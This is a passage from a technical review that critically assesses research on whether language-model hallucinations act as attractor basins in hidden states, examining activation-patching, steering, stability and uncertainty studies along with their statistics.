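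A useful comparison would be between correct runs that began with different tokens. If these runs separate from each other as much as correct runs separate from hallucinated ones, the separation is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) measures how much a single token affects the final answer. Its method takes one generated text and, at each token, resamples the continuation from that token and from alternatives the model might have chosen. In text from GPT-3.5, the experiments found forking tokens, which sharply change the distribution of final answers. *Forking Fast* (2026) adds that the distribution typically stays stable for long stretches between forks, but that sampling noise can look like a fork when there are few samples. With 20 samples, the standard error on an outcome with a true probability of 50 per cent is 11 percentage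 points.

A lookup table could contain forking tokens too, so they aren't evidence of basins.

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) removed the randomness entirely by making models process both a right and a wrong one-token answer to the same query. In Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and StableLM-2 1.6B, the hidden states for the two answers rotated away from each other while keeping roughly the same length. Qwen2 1.5B, a close relative of the only model Akarlar tested, did not show this effect. Because the inputs still differ by a token, this design cannot isolate a basin either.

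### Moving hidden states between runs

Akarlar's main evidence comes from activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. Akarlar took a hallucinated run and a correct run of the same prompt, copied the newest token's state at a chosen layer from one into the other, and let the model continue generating. A correction is a hallucinated run that becomes correct after receiving a state from a correct run, and a corruption is the reverse.

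Each combination of layer and step had 24 trials, three for each of eight bifurcating prompts. The table gives the results for patches made one step after the first token was sampled.

| Patch | Average over 28 layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct state into hallucinated run | 16.0% corrected | 33.3% (layer 24) |
| Hallucinated state into correct run | 68.5% corrupted | 87.5% (layer 20) |

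Akarlar also ran three controls. Copying in a correct state from a different prompt produced correct answers in 12.5 per cent of trials, and so did copying in a state from another hallucinated run. Sampling the prompt afresh with no patch produced 5 correct answers in 48 (10.4 per cent). The best correction rate was significantly higher than the rate for fresh samples (p = 0.025), but the comparison with patches from other prompts narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.056).

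Because of this asymmetry, Akarlar describes hallucination as a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. In 12.5 per cent of correction trials at layer 24, the patched run produced an output that was neither correct nor hallucinated. Akarlar counts this as further support because a state can leave one basin without reaching the other. However, any disruptive patch could produce such outputs.

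### The missing baseline

All three controls concern correction. To interpret the corruption rate, we need to know how often these runs would have given false answers anyway, which Akarlar doesn't report. The paper instead compares corruption with the 10.4 per cent chance that a fresh sample is *correct*, and describes even the weakest layer's 54.2 per cent as five times the baseline.

The counts for individual prompts add up to 297 hallucinated completions out of 540 across the 27 bifurcating prompts, or 55 per cent. Compared with this rough baseline, an average corruption rate of 68.5 per cent is a modest effect.

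The 10.4 per cent is also low compared with the same counts. Of the 540 completions, 175 (32 per cent) were correct, and even the eight prompts with the fewest correct completions averaged 16 per cent. Either Akarlar's eight patching prompts were among those the model usually gets wrong, or something about the sampling or grading changed between the two experiments.

Neither possibility helps the basin account much. If the eight prompts were typical, a fresh sample would be correct 32 per cent of the time, and the best patch (33.3 per cent) would have achieved nothing. If they were the eight with the fewest correct completions, a fresh sample would be hallucinated between 74 and 81 per cent of the time, which is more than the average corruption rate, so the asymmetry would exist before any patching.

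Fresh samples aren't the ideal baseline either, because a patched run has already passed its first token. It would be better to keep that token, leave the hidden state alone and resample the rest. The effect of corruption would then be

P(false | correct run's first token, patched) − P(false | correct run's first token, not patched)

with the matching difference for correction. A further control would copy states between two correct runs. If that also spoiled many answers, the damage would come from the replacement itself and not from anything specific to hallucination.

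### Noise in the patching results

Even if all 28 layers were equally effective, the best one would look good by chance. If every layer had a true correction rate of 16 per cent and the trials were independent, then with 24 trials per layer, at least one layer would reach 33.3 per cent more than half the time. Similarly, if every layer had a true corruption rate of 68.5 per cent, at least one would reach the 87.5 per cent peak more than half the time. Chance alone would give the measured rates a standard deviation across layers of about 7.5 points for correction and 9.5 for corruption. The actual figures were 6.5 and 9.1, so there is no sign that any layer is special.

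Repeated measurements at the same layer and step also differ. At layer 20, one step in, the correction rate was 20.8 per cent in the comparison of layers, 29.2 per cent in a comparison of steps, 12.5 per cent in a test of longer interventions and 33.3 per cent in the table of controls. The last figure may be mislabelled, since it matches the result for layer 24. The corruption rate was 87.5 per cent in the comparison of layers and 58.3 per cent in the test of longer interventions.

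Akarlar claims that escaping a hallucination takes sustained effort. The correction rate rose from 12.5 to 33.3 per cent, or from 3 trials to 8, when layer 20 was patched for four steps in a row instead of one. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six, and the 12.5 per cent is the lowest of the four measurements. Corruption also rose with longer patching, from 58.3 to 75.0 per cent, so longer patching seems to make both correction and corruption more likely, if it has any effect.

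Akarlar lists the small samples and the lack of correction for testing 28 layers among the study's limitations, and recommends a follow-up with at least 100 trials per condition and layers chosen in advance.

### Why damage can be easier than repair

Even if a larger experiment with proper baselines confirmed the asymmetry, a basin might not be the cause. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a component C that is active only if two others, A and B, both are. Breaking A in a working run switches C off, but repairing only A in a run where A and B are both broken leaves C off. This produces the asymmetry without anything in the circuit moving towards an attractor. If C instead needs only one of A and B, the asymmetry reverses.

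To continue "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe" correctly, the model plausibly has to retrieve where the Amazon is, notice the conflict and contradict the premise. Akarlar's patch changes one position at one layer. The token that began the wrong continuation is still in the text, and the model's states at earlier layers still reflect it.

That prompt also has more wrong completions than correct ones, because a correct completion has to reject the premise, while almost any fluent sentence about the river's effect on Europe accepts it. A patch that only scrambled the run would therefore produce more corruptions than corrections.

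*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) found that models are easier to steer through their hidden states at tokens where they are more uncertain. A correction may therefore also fail because the model strongly favours the wrong answer, whether or not that answer has a basin. Akarlar's data could test this. The Myanmar prompt, with 17 hallucinations in 20, should be harder to correct than the prompt that assumes Tokyo is in China, which had 5.

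Akarlar offers one more argument for a restoring force. A direction in the hidden states identified hallucination with about 80 per cent accuracy, but removing it during generation didn't prevent hallucination, and the signal reappeared within two or three steps. A basin could restore the signal, but so could ordinary attention, because the model attends to the prompt and its own wrong words at every step and can recompute the signal from them. Jaca and colleagues' experiments with restricted attention showed how much of a disturbance persists through this route.

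### Predicting errors from the prompt

Akarlar also tested whether the hidden state can be used to predict hallucination before the model has written anything. A linear predictor used the state at the last token of each prompt to estimate how often the model would hallucinate on that prompt. Each estimate came from a predictor trained on the other 60 prompts. At layer 15, the estimates correlated with the measured rates at r = 0.776, far above what shuffled data produced.

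Most of this correlation probably arises because the hidden states encode the type of prompt. The correlation was already 0.621 at layer 0, before much processing. Within categories, it was positive only for the factual prompts (0.45, p = 0.066); it was −0.05 for the invented-entity prompts and −0.20 for the false-premise prompts. Predicting each prompt's rate from the average of the other prompts in its category, without using hidden states, gives a correlation of about 0.84 on Akarlar's counts, which is better than the published predictor's.

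Akarlar grouped the states into five clusters and called one of them the saddle cluster, after the saddle points that lie on basin boundaries. It consists of 13 false-premise prompts, nearly all of which bifurcate. But nearly all false-premise prompts bifurcate, so any cluster of such prompts would look the same. Akarlar's fairly cautious interpretation is that the prompt selects one of a few broad regimes and sampling decides individual outcomes within it. This is reasonable, but it doesn't require a basin boundary or a saddle point.

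### A basin around a default state

Cherukuri and Varshney propose a different basin for wrong answers, centered on a default state μ, the model's average state over about 1,000 nearly empty prompts. At each layer, the basin is a ball of radius r around μ. Their definition requires that states entering the ball stay in it and that they all produce the same output distribution, whatever the prompt.

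Taken literally, the requirement that outputs be identical excludes most of the hallucinations in Akarlar's experiment. False completions about an invented battle and an invented mineral are about different things, so they cannot both come from a region where the prompt has no influence.

The central theorem is about trapping. It assumes that over some range of layers, every layer f brings states in the ball closer to the centre:

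‖f(h) − μ_next‖ ≤ α‖h − μ‖, with α below 1

Here μ_next is the centre at the following layer. A state that enters the ball is then at most αⁿr from the centre after n layers. With α = 0.9, this distance is at most 35 per cent of the radius after ten layers. The proof is sound, but the result follows directly from the theorem's assumption that every layer moves states towards the centre. Whether trained layers do so is the open question.

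Cherukuri and Varshney try to derive the contraction from uninformative prompts, on which they expect attention to spread evenly over all tokens. Their formula is

α = L_N(1 + L_A + L_F)

where L_A, L_F and L_N limit how much attention, the MLP and normalisation can stretch a difference between two states. They argue that a suitable radius and sufficiently even attention will bring α below 1. But shrinking the ball cannot reduce these factors below their values at its centre. If L_A and L_F add up to 0.5 there, α is below 1 only if L_N is below 0.67, which would have to be measured. The proof also normalises the running total after each layer's addition, whereas the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in their experiments leave that total unnormalised until the end. Elsewhere they rely on the Jacobian's eigenvalues being below 1, which does not ensure contraction when the layers differ.

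### How well right and wrong answers separate

Cherukuri and Varshney averaged the states for answers labelled as hallucinated, did the same for factual answers, and classified each state by its distances to these two centres. They did not average over uninformative prompts, so the experiments don't test the default state directly. The table shows the AUROC of this classification at the best layer for each model.

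| Benchmark | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (chained facts) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.912 | – | – |
| HaluEval (short answers) | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.727 | 0.571 | 0.704 |
| HaluEval (summaries) | 0.681 | 0.663 | 0.508 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.741 | 0.738 | 0.607 | 0.944 | 0.939 |

In the small models, right and wrong answers separate well for factual questions but much less well for summaries and misconceptions. Cherukuri and Varshney explain this by the number of acceptable answers. When a question has one right answer, errors collapse to a point, but a summary can be good in many ways. They suggest that misconceptions are confident memories that look like correct ones inside the model.

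The two larger models show the opposite pattern, separating misconceptions best and short factual answers worst, although they were tested on at most 1,000 examples per benchmark. Since the tasks were the same, the task alone cannot explain this reversal.

Their theorem about task type also conflicts with their measurements. It states that the ratio of the variance of factual states to the variance of hallucinated states is at least C log(|A| + 1), where |A| is the number of valid answers. The number of valid summaries is unlimited, so the ratio for summaries should be enormous. In their data it was 1.01 to 1.45 for summaries and 1.82 to 10 for questions with one answer. The theorem can hold only if C varies greatly between tasks, in which case it predicts little.

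The perfect scores on MuSiQue are also somewhat suspect. They occur at layer 1 or layer 3, before the network has done much processing. The template for these prompts includes an answer, so a consistent difference in how the right and wrong answers are written could be enough to produce them. Either way, a high AUROC shows only that two groups of states differ. Cherukuri and Varshney nevertheless rely largely on this score to decide whether a basin is present, and the closest they come to testing trapping is on one model, one benchmark and one layer.

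### Steering towards and away from hallucination

Cherukuri and Varshney also moved hidden states on purpose. They blended factual states with the hallucination centre,

h_α = (1 − α)h + αμ_hall

in eleven steps from α = 0 to α = 1, and measured how the probability of hallucination changed. In a stronger version, they injected the corresponding shift into the model while it was generating, so that later layers could respond. They compared this with pushes in a random direction and in one perpendicular to the basin direction, and report that pushing towards the centre raised the probability of hallucination. For the reverse, they added a vector pointing from the hallucinated average to the factual one, at strengths from 0 to 0.5, and report that the probability fell.

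In both cases, the probability comes from a logistic classifier trained to tell hallucinated states from factual ones, not from checking whether the answers were true. These effects appear as curves and bars, and the text states no effect size. The injections during generation used five prompts.

A classifier of this kind would show a large effect even if the model's answers never changed. Suppose it gives a typical factual state a score of −3, which corresponds to a 4.7 per cent probability of hallucination, and the hallucination centre a score of 3, or 95.3 per cent. Moving a state from one to the other raises the probability twentyfold because that is the difference the classifier learned. Random and perpendicular pushes will have little effect, since the score depends little on those directions. Counting the model's true and false answers to a few hundred questions before and after the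 injection would provide much better evidence.

### A default that fades with context

There is good evidence that language models have *some* default for uninformative input, though it doesn't behave like a trap. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters and found a single direction in the output layer that encodes how common each token is in ordinary text. The length of the final hidden state along this direction, suitably scaled, gives a number λ, and the model's prediction for a token w is approximately

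p(w | context) ∝ p_frequency(w)^λ × L(w)

where L(w) is the support the context gives to w. If one token is 100 times as common as another, frequency alone favours it tenfold at λ = 0.5 and only 1.6-fold at λ = 0.1.

On Wikipedia passages, λ was high at the start and fell quickly as the text went on. When the researchers shuffled the tokens, λ stayed high. When they joined two unrelated articles, λ jumped at the join and then fell again as the second article supplied context.

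That recovery is the opposite of trapping, because the model moves away from its default as soon as it has information to work with. Lowering λ artificially also improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's results on school mathematics problems, which suggests that models may rely on the default more than they should. The comparison isn't exact, since Liu and colleagues measured the final hidden state on ordinary text, while Cherukuri and Varshney make a claim about every layer during hallucination. Still, a default towards common tokens would produce commas and articles, so it doesn't explain why a model would give a detailed account of a battle that never happened.

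### Wrong answers as shallow minima

Awadhiya's *Reasoning as Attractor Dynamics* reverses Akarlar's picture. It treats correct chains of reasoning as lying in deep, wide basins and hallucinations as sharp, unstable minima. The method samples several chains, assigns each an energy E based on the entropy along it, and weights each in proportion to e^(−βE), so low-energy chains count for more.

Suppose two chains reach the answer 12 with energies of 1.0 and 1.2, and one reaches 15 with an energy of 0.5. At β = 1, the answer 12 wins with a total weight of 0.67 against 0.61. At β = 2, the answer 15 wins with a weight of 0.37 against 0.23. Raising β therefore makes it easier for one low-energy chain to outweigh several others that agree.

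With this method, Phi-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 84.7 to 90.1 per cent. The relevant comparison is with an unweighted vote over the same chains, because combining several samples often improves accuracy without any energy function, as voting did in the sudoku experiments. The energy describes the model's output distribution, so low entropy means the model was confident about a chain. It does not necessarily mean that a wide range of starting states leads to that chain.

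*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) offers some evidence against both orderings. It studied Llama-3.1-70B as an agent that answers questions by alternating between reasoning and looking things up, and measured how similar the hidden states were across repeated runs at the fourth step. Greater similarity went with more consistent behavior later on (a correlation of magnitude 0.35). But the measure did not distinguish questions on which the agent had settled on a wrong answer from those on which it had settled on a right one. If wrong answers had much deeper or much shallower basins than right ones, one might expect the similarity to differ. However, similarity between undisturbed runs measures depth only indirectly, because a basin's depth shows in how the state responds when something pushes it.

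### A measurement that would separate the accounts

The literature therefore describes a false answer in four ways: as a deep basin, a collapse to a default state, the absence of a basin, or a shallow minimum beside deeper correct ones. These descriptions predict different results when researchers push a hidden state partway towards a rival answer.

The test would use questions that a model answers the same way in every sample, some always correctly and some always incorrectly. Researchers would match the two groups on the probability the model gives its answer, since uncertainty affects how easily a model is steered. They would then rotate the hidden state just before the answer by increasing angles, and record the angle at which the answer changes and the path the state takes afterwards.

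| Account of false answers | Angle needed to change a false answer | Path of the pushed state |
|---|---|---|
| Deep basin (Akarlar) | Larger than for a true answer | Returns to its own earlier path |
| Default state (Cherukuri and Varshney) | Large | Approaches the average for uninformative prompts, whatever the question |
| No basin (Liang and colleagues) | No clear prediction | Does not return |
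| Shallow minimum (Awadhiya) | Smaller than for a true answer | Returns only after small pushes |

Liang and colleagues' account makes no clear prediction about the angle, because under it the output layer can be confident wherever the state is. Awadhiya's account concerns whole chains of reasoning, so applying it to hidden states is also a stretch.

Akarlar's basins extend over successive tokens, so the test would have to follow the state through later tokens as well as later layers. To follow it through later tokens, the researchers should feed the same text to the pushed and undisturbed runs. If each run generated its own continuation, the two would soon be processing different words, and the sampled-token problem would arise again.

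The wrong answers should also come from several kinds of question. The model sometimes names the right capital of Myanmar, so it has evidently learned the fact, and the absence of a basin cannot explain why it usually says Yangon. It cannot have learned anything about the Battle of Thornfield. A deep basin might describe one of these errors and the absence of a basin the other, and averaging over both would hide the difference.

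## Whether stable hidden states go with consistent and correct answers

Experiments that perturb or replace hidden states tend to be small. Observational studies can be much larger, because researchers only have to run a model, record its states or output probabilities, and check its answers. These studies can show whether stability correlates with correctness, but they can't easily show that one causes the other, since a third factor, such as the difficulty of the question, may affect both.

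### Drift when a question changes form

Shi and colleagues also compared latent state stability, their score from the first section, with accuracy. The score is 1/(1 + d), where d measures how far the hidden state for an item (a fact or a mathematics problem) drifts between versions of the question.

To remove the shift that a type of variant causes in all items alike, Shi and colleagues fit a map A that rescales, rotates and shifts the states so that they match the original ones as closely as possible. They fit it on other items, so that it cannot adapt to the item they are scoring. The drift is then

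d = ‖A(v) − v₀‖ / β

where v is the item's average state for that type of variant, v₀ is its state for the original question, and β is the median distance between two items of the same kind. Suppose translation moves nearly every state by (3, 0) but moves one item's state by (3, 1). Removing the shared shift leaves a drift of (0, 1). If β is 4, then d is 0.25 and the stability score is 0.8.

The shared shifts accounted for 93 to 96 per cent of the squared drift. Removing them makes items comparable, but the model's answers still depend on the whole state, so if a shared shift worsens many answers at once, the stability score will not reflect it.

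A second score, knowledge topology stability, describes a group of items, such as all the questions about people's native languages. It ranks the distances between every pair of items under each of two conditions, then correlates the two rankings. If every distance doubles, the score stays at 1, because the order has not changed. The score falls when items that were close together end up far apart relative to the others. Because it covers the whole group, it doesn't show which item's state has moved.

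To relate the scores to behavior, Shi and colleagues kept only the items a model had answered correctly in their original form. They left out one type of variant at a time, computed stability from the other types, and measured accuracy on the omitted type. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy was 83.8 per cent on stable items and 66.3 per cent on unstable ones. Accuracy was 90.1 per cent in groups with a stable arrangement and 65.8 per cent in groups without one.

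In some of the failures, the hidden state drifted in an interpretable direction. One model placed Acolman Municipality in Mexico when asked the original question but in Pakistan after the context changed, and its hidden state moved towards those of items whose answer was Pakistan. A state that crossed a basin boundary would move this way. But Shi and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the errors, and a state that encodes a different answer should resemble other states that encode that answer, whether or not the network has basins.

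The same data could show whether the hidden states for different wordings of a question move closer together from one layer to the next, as finite-time attraction predicts, but the published scores are averaged over layers and so don't show this.

### Difficulty and output confidence

Items that a model barely knows might show more drift and more failures without the drift causing the failures. Keeping only the items that the model first answered correctly removes the hardest ones, but it still leaves some that the model knows well and some that it barely got right. Shi and colleagues did not match the stable and unstable items on difficulty or on the probability the model gave its original answer.

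The researchers checked whether adding stability to the model's output improves predictions of failure. Each row of the table gives the AUROC for predicting failures on one held-out type of variant.

| Predictor | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Output features only | 0.599 | 0.715 |
| With latent state stability | 0.610 | 0.717 |
| With knowledge topology stability | 0.615 | 0.726 |
| With both | 0.615 | 0.733 |

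For the 7B model, the stability of an item's hidden state adds only 0.002, so the 17-point accuracy gap between stable and unstable items mostly overlaps with information already in the output. The group score adds more, but it may only reflect which kinds of question are hard to answer in any form. Adding a question-type label to the output features would test this.

A separate analysis did control for question type, as well as for model and variant type. Adding an item's drift to these controls raised the AUROC for predicting changed answers by 1.2 points. When the researchers removed the wrong shared shift, by using the map for another variant type, the gain was close to zero. Drift therefore seems to carry a little information about individual items.

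Their one intervention is less informative than it looks. They took a variant of a question and replaced the state at its last token with the state from the original version. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer 87 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when the state came from a different item of the same kind. Between 40 and 50 per cent of the way through the network, the figures were 38 and 36 per cent. Late states evidently carry the answer. However, the state at the last position after the last layer completely determines the next token, so copying in a late state that led to the right answer should usually restore that answer, whatever caused the error.

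### Comparing stability between models

Across all 16 models, the published averages for accuracy and latent state stability have a correlation of only about 0.05. In the Llama family, both rose with each increase in size from 1 to 70 billion parameters. But from Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen2.5-32B, average accuracy rose from 78.4 to 81.1 per cent while stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480. Accuracy also rose and stability fell between the 13B and 32B versions of OLMo 2.

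The ranking of models depends heavily on how stability is measured, so this result does not show that large models have fragile knowledge. Before comparing states, Shi and colleagues used a linear map to convert each layer's states into the form they would take at the end of the network. Using the raw states instead gave a ranking of models that correlated at only 0.47 with the original, and leaving out the division by β lowered the correlation to 0.23. The ranking of items within a model changed less, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.65. The score is thus more useful for identifying which of a model's answers are fragile than for comparing the stability of different models.

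### Instability during a chain of reasoning

A model can also become unstable partway through a single answer. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, looked for this in the next-token probabilities, without using hidden states at all. At each token t they computed

I_t = D_t + H_t

H_t is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many tokens are plausible. D_t is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between this prediction and the previous one, which is zero when the two are identical. The instability of the whole answer is the highest value of I_t.

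Wrong answers tended to have higher peaks. On 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the peak predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.71 in six Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages, the AUROC was 0.57 to 0.68.

Most of the combined signal's predictive power comes from entropy. In a test with 300 problems and Llama-3.2-1B, the combined signal had an AUROC of 0.657, the entropy peak alone 0.650 and the divergence peak alone 0.511, which is about chance. The divergence result isn't surprising, because consecutive predictions concern different words. After "the", a model predicts a noun, and after the noun it predicts something else, so the prediction changes greatly even when the reasoning is going well. Entropy also has a larger range, because Chen and colleagues used the 50 most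 probable tokens, so entropy can reach 3.9, while divergence cannot exceed 0.69. Their "dynamic instability" therefore largely measures how uncertain the model is at its least confident step.

The more original finding concerns timing. In 100 answers from Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy depended on where in the answer the peak occurred.

| Position of the peak | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 57 | 46% |
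| Second quarter | 29 | 35% |
| Second half | 14 | 14% |

Chen and colleagues interpret early peaks as moments from which the model can recover, and late peaks as breakdowns that leave too little time to recover. But the last row is based on only 2 correct answers out of 14. An exact test comparing it with the first row gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is suggestive at best for a pattern in one small model. The same ordering appeared when they looked for the peak only within the first 50 tokens, so differences in answer length are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

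An early peak may reflect uncertainty about how to begin rather than instability that the model later recovers from. A solution can start in many ways, so the first few tokens are often uncertain even when the model can reliably solve the problem. If no later step is more uncertain, the peak falls early. A late peak would then reflect uncertainty about the calculation. Comparing peaks at the same kind of step, such as the first time the model writes a number, would help separate the two explanations.

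Chen and colleagues also give an account in terms of basins, in which a state can move from a basin of wrong continuations to a basin of right ones but then needs a minimum number of tokens to settle. Their proof that a late correction will probably fail assumes that a state entering the right basin with too few tokens left is unlikely to end correctly, so the proof is not evidence for that assumption. They present the theory as an intuition and did not measure any basins.

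### More movement in correct reasoning

If unstable reasoning were generally bad, one might expect hidden states to change less along correct solutions. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, found the opposite in models trained to reason at length before answering. They measured how far the state at each layer moves from one token to the next,

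Δ_time = ‖h_t − h_(t−1)‖

and averaged it over the tokens and layers. The table shows how well this average picks out correct solutions, next to a much simpler predictor, the shortness of the output. An AUROC above 0.5 in the movement columns means that correct solutions involved more movement, and one below 0.5 means that they involved less.

| Model | Movement, MATH-500 | Shortness, MATH-500 | Movement, GSM8K | Shortness, GSM8K |
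|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| SmolLM3-3B (reasoning) | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Hidden states moved more on correct answers than on wrong ones in all five reasoning models, but less in the two ordinary models. The relationship between movement and correctness therefore depends on the type of model, even on the same mathematics problems. This also resolves most of the apparent conflict with Chen and colleagues, who studied ordinary Llama and Qwen2.5 models and measured something close to output uncertainty.

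Shortness was the better predictor in every row. Reasoning models tend to write less when they solve a problem, and a long failed attempt may contain repetition in which the states barely change. Furuya and Tanimura's main score, StALT, does better by giving more weight to layers that change the state more. In the Qwen3 models, it beat shortness on graduate-level science questions, with AUROCs of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.72 against 0.59, 0.66 and 0.68. In SmolLM3 and gpt-oss-20b, shortness was still better. StALT also remained predictive among outputs of similar length, though they checked this only for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500.

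Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the size of the movement matters more than its direction, because a version based on cosine similarity often scored below 0.5. On GSM8K, it scored 0.19, 0.17 and 0.16 for the three Qwen3 models. But cosine similarity falls as direction changes more, so a score of 0.17 means that lower similarity between consecutive states predicts a right answer with an AUROC of 0.83, about as good as StALT. Changes of direction therefore appear to carry much the same information, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects the length of the hidden states.

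Interventions on Qwen3-4B suggest that StALT tracks how much work the model does, not whether its answer is right. When the prompt included part or all of a worked solution, accuracy rose but StALT fell for both correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning the model on solutions to the same problems also raised accuracy slightly and lowered StALT. But this interpretation has exceptions. Turning on the model's thinking mode improved accuracy on both the mathematics problems and the graduate-level science questions, but it raised StALT on the mathematics problems and lowered it on the science questions.

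In Qwen3-0.6B, hidden states moved more in right solutions than in wrong ones, and the difference was concentrated near the end of the output. If, as attractor accounts suggest, the state settles into a basin as the model approaches the right answer, consecutive states should have become more alike there. The result does not rule out a basin, because every new token is a new input that forces the state to change. But it means researchers cannot treat low movement as a sign that a model has settled on the right answer.

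### Uncertainty scores from convergence across layers

In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues follow each token's hidden state through the layers rather than from token to token. At each layer, they compute the state's cosine similarity to the state after the last layer, which gives a curve that ends at 1. They then find the layer where the curve bends most sharply and calculate two scores. The stability score is 1 minus the variance of the similarity up to the bend. The convergence score is the average slope of the curve from the bend to the last layer.

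The convergence score does not measure what its name suggests. Adding up the changes from one layer to the next leaves only the difference between the two ends, so the average slope is always

(1 − s_τ) / (L − τ)

In a model with 32 layers, a bend at layer 20 with a similarity of 0.4 gives a score of 0.05, whether the state then approaches its final direction steadily or swings back and forth. For a bend at the same layer, a state still far from its final direction scores as *more* confident than one close to it.

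Even so, the combined score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.84 across six Qwen and Llama models and four question-answering benchmarks. To compute it, Bu and colleagues averaged the two scores for each token, then combined the token scores using weights from one attention head. The combined score outperformed semantic entropy, a standard method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. It also needs only one run of the model, which cut the computing time for a 7B model from about 25 hours to 1.

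It's hard to say why combining the two scores works. On its own, the stability score had an AUROC below 0.5 in 10 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and the convergence score's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.68. For Qwen-7B on the SQuAD benchmark, the two scores had AUROCs of 0.41 and 0.50 separately but 0.72 together. Two weak scores can produce a strong one if their errors cancel. That may happen here, since a curve that starts low tends to have both a high variance and a steep slope. If so, the useful quantity is some combination of the two, and neither early stability nor rapid convergence reliably indicates a right answer by itself.

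Token weighting also matters. Using a plain average instead lowered the AUROC for Llama 8B on the Natural Questions benchmark from 0.84 to 0.68. The combined score was almost uncorrelated with semantic entropy (correlations of 0.01 to 0.14), which is surprising because both predict correctness. An independent replication would be more useful than further benchmarks.

### Movement and location

A more basic problem with measuring movement alone is that we can't tell from the distance a state moves whether it is settling, unless we also know where it started. For example, one step of the map tanh(2x) moves 0.1 up to 0.197 and 0.834 up to 0.931. Both states move by about 0.097, but the first is speeding up as it leaves the basin boundary, while the second is slowing down as it nears the attractor.

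*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) reports that the same is true in language models. The study gave models multiple-choice questions with each candidate answer filled in, and trained a detector to pick the correct candidate from the hidden states. An earlier detector used only the displacements from layer to layer. The new one also uses the state's location, given as a coarse region, chosen from 128 that the detector learns, and as the state's direction, ignoring its length, at six layers in the middle of the network.

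The researchers trained each detector on one benchmark and tested it on others, so that it could not rely on the wording of a particular dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, a detector trained on ARC-Challenge science questions using both location and displacement chose correctly 75.2 per cent of the time on unseen reasoning benchmarks, compared with 63.2 per cent for displacement alone and 64.1 per cent for a linear probe of a single layer. Across six training benchmarks, adding location to displacement raised accuracy by between 7 and 12 points. Making the displacement detector four times as wide did not close the gap. Location also helped in Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

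This would be expected on a basin account, since the outcome depends on where a state lies relative to the boundaries, but also on any account in which hidden states encode the answer. The 128 regions are categories that were useful to the detector, and the study did not test whether the network draws states towards them. Some regions are associated with correctness. On a set of stories with two possible endings each, the region alone predicted whether an ending was right 88.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy was 81.2 per cent, but always guessing "wrong" would score 75 per cent.

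On three of four sets of factual claims, choosing the candidate to which Llama gave the highest likelihood worked better than using detectors trained only on reasoning questions. For factual completions drawn from news articles, likelihood was right 72.3 per cent of the time and the detector 58.2 per cent. On the reasoning benchmarks, the detector was ahead by about 18 points.

The task was also easier than monitoring a model in use, because one of the supplied candidates was always correct and the detector only had to rank them. The models wrote no reasoning of their own, so the "reasoning errors" in the title are wrong candidates, not mistakes in a chain of steps.

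### When the truth boundary moves

Some researchers use "stability" for a property of a probe, a simple classifier trained to read something from hidden states. A truth probe draws a boundary between the states for true statements and the states for false ones. Dies and colleagues (2025) measured how far this boundary shifts when the definition of truth changes. A statement that is true only within a novel, for instance, could be counted as true or as false. Only the labels change, while the model and its hidden states stay the same. A large shift therefore means that the probe's boundary depends on the labelling, not that the model's answers will change when someone rewords a question.

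The hidden states can also change while the probe stays fixed. In experiments in 2026, a model could represent information as factual early in a conversation and as non-factual later, or the reverse. The change mostly affected information relevant to the conversation, not general knowledge. It also occurred when the model merely processed a script written by a different model, but it was much weaker when the context was explicitly a science-fiction story. This may happen because the model adopts a role that the conversation suggests.

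This complicates any detector based on hidden states. A probe trained on isolated questions may give inverted readings after a long conversation, even though each state is a regular response to its context. The same problem could affect basin centres, since researchers usually compute them from short prompts. A state far from its usual centre late in a conversation may reflect a change of role rather than loss of the fact.

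### Errors that stability cannot reveal

Drift across rewordings is suited to finding correct answers that would become wrong if the question were phrased differently, and entropy peaks can identify answers that include a step where the model's predictions were uncertain. Movement between tokens is harder to use, because more movement goes with correct answers in some types of model and with wrong answers in others.

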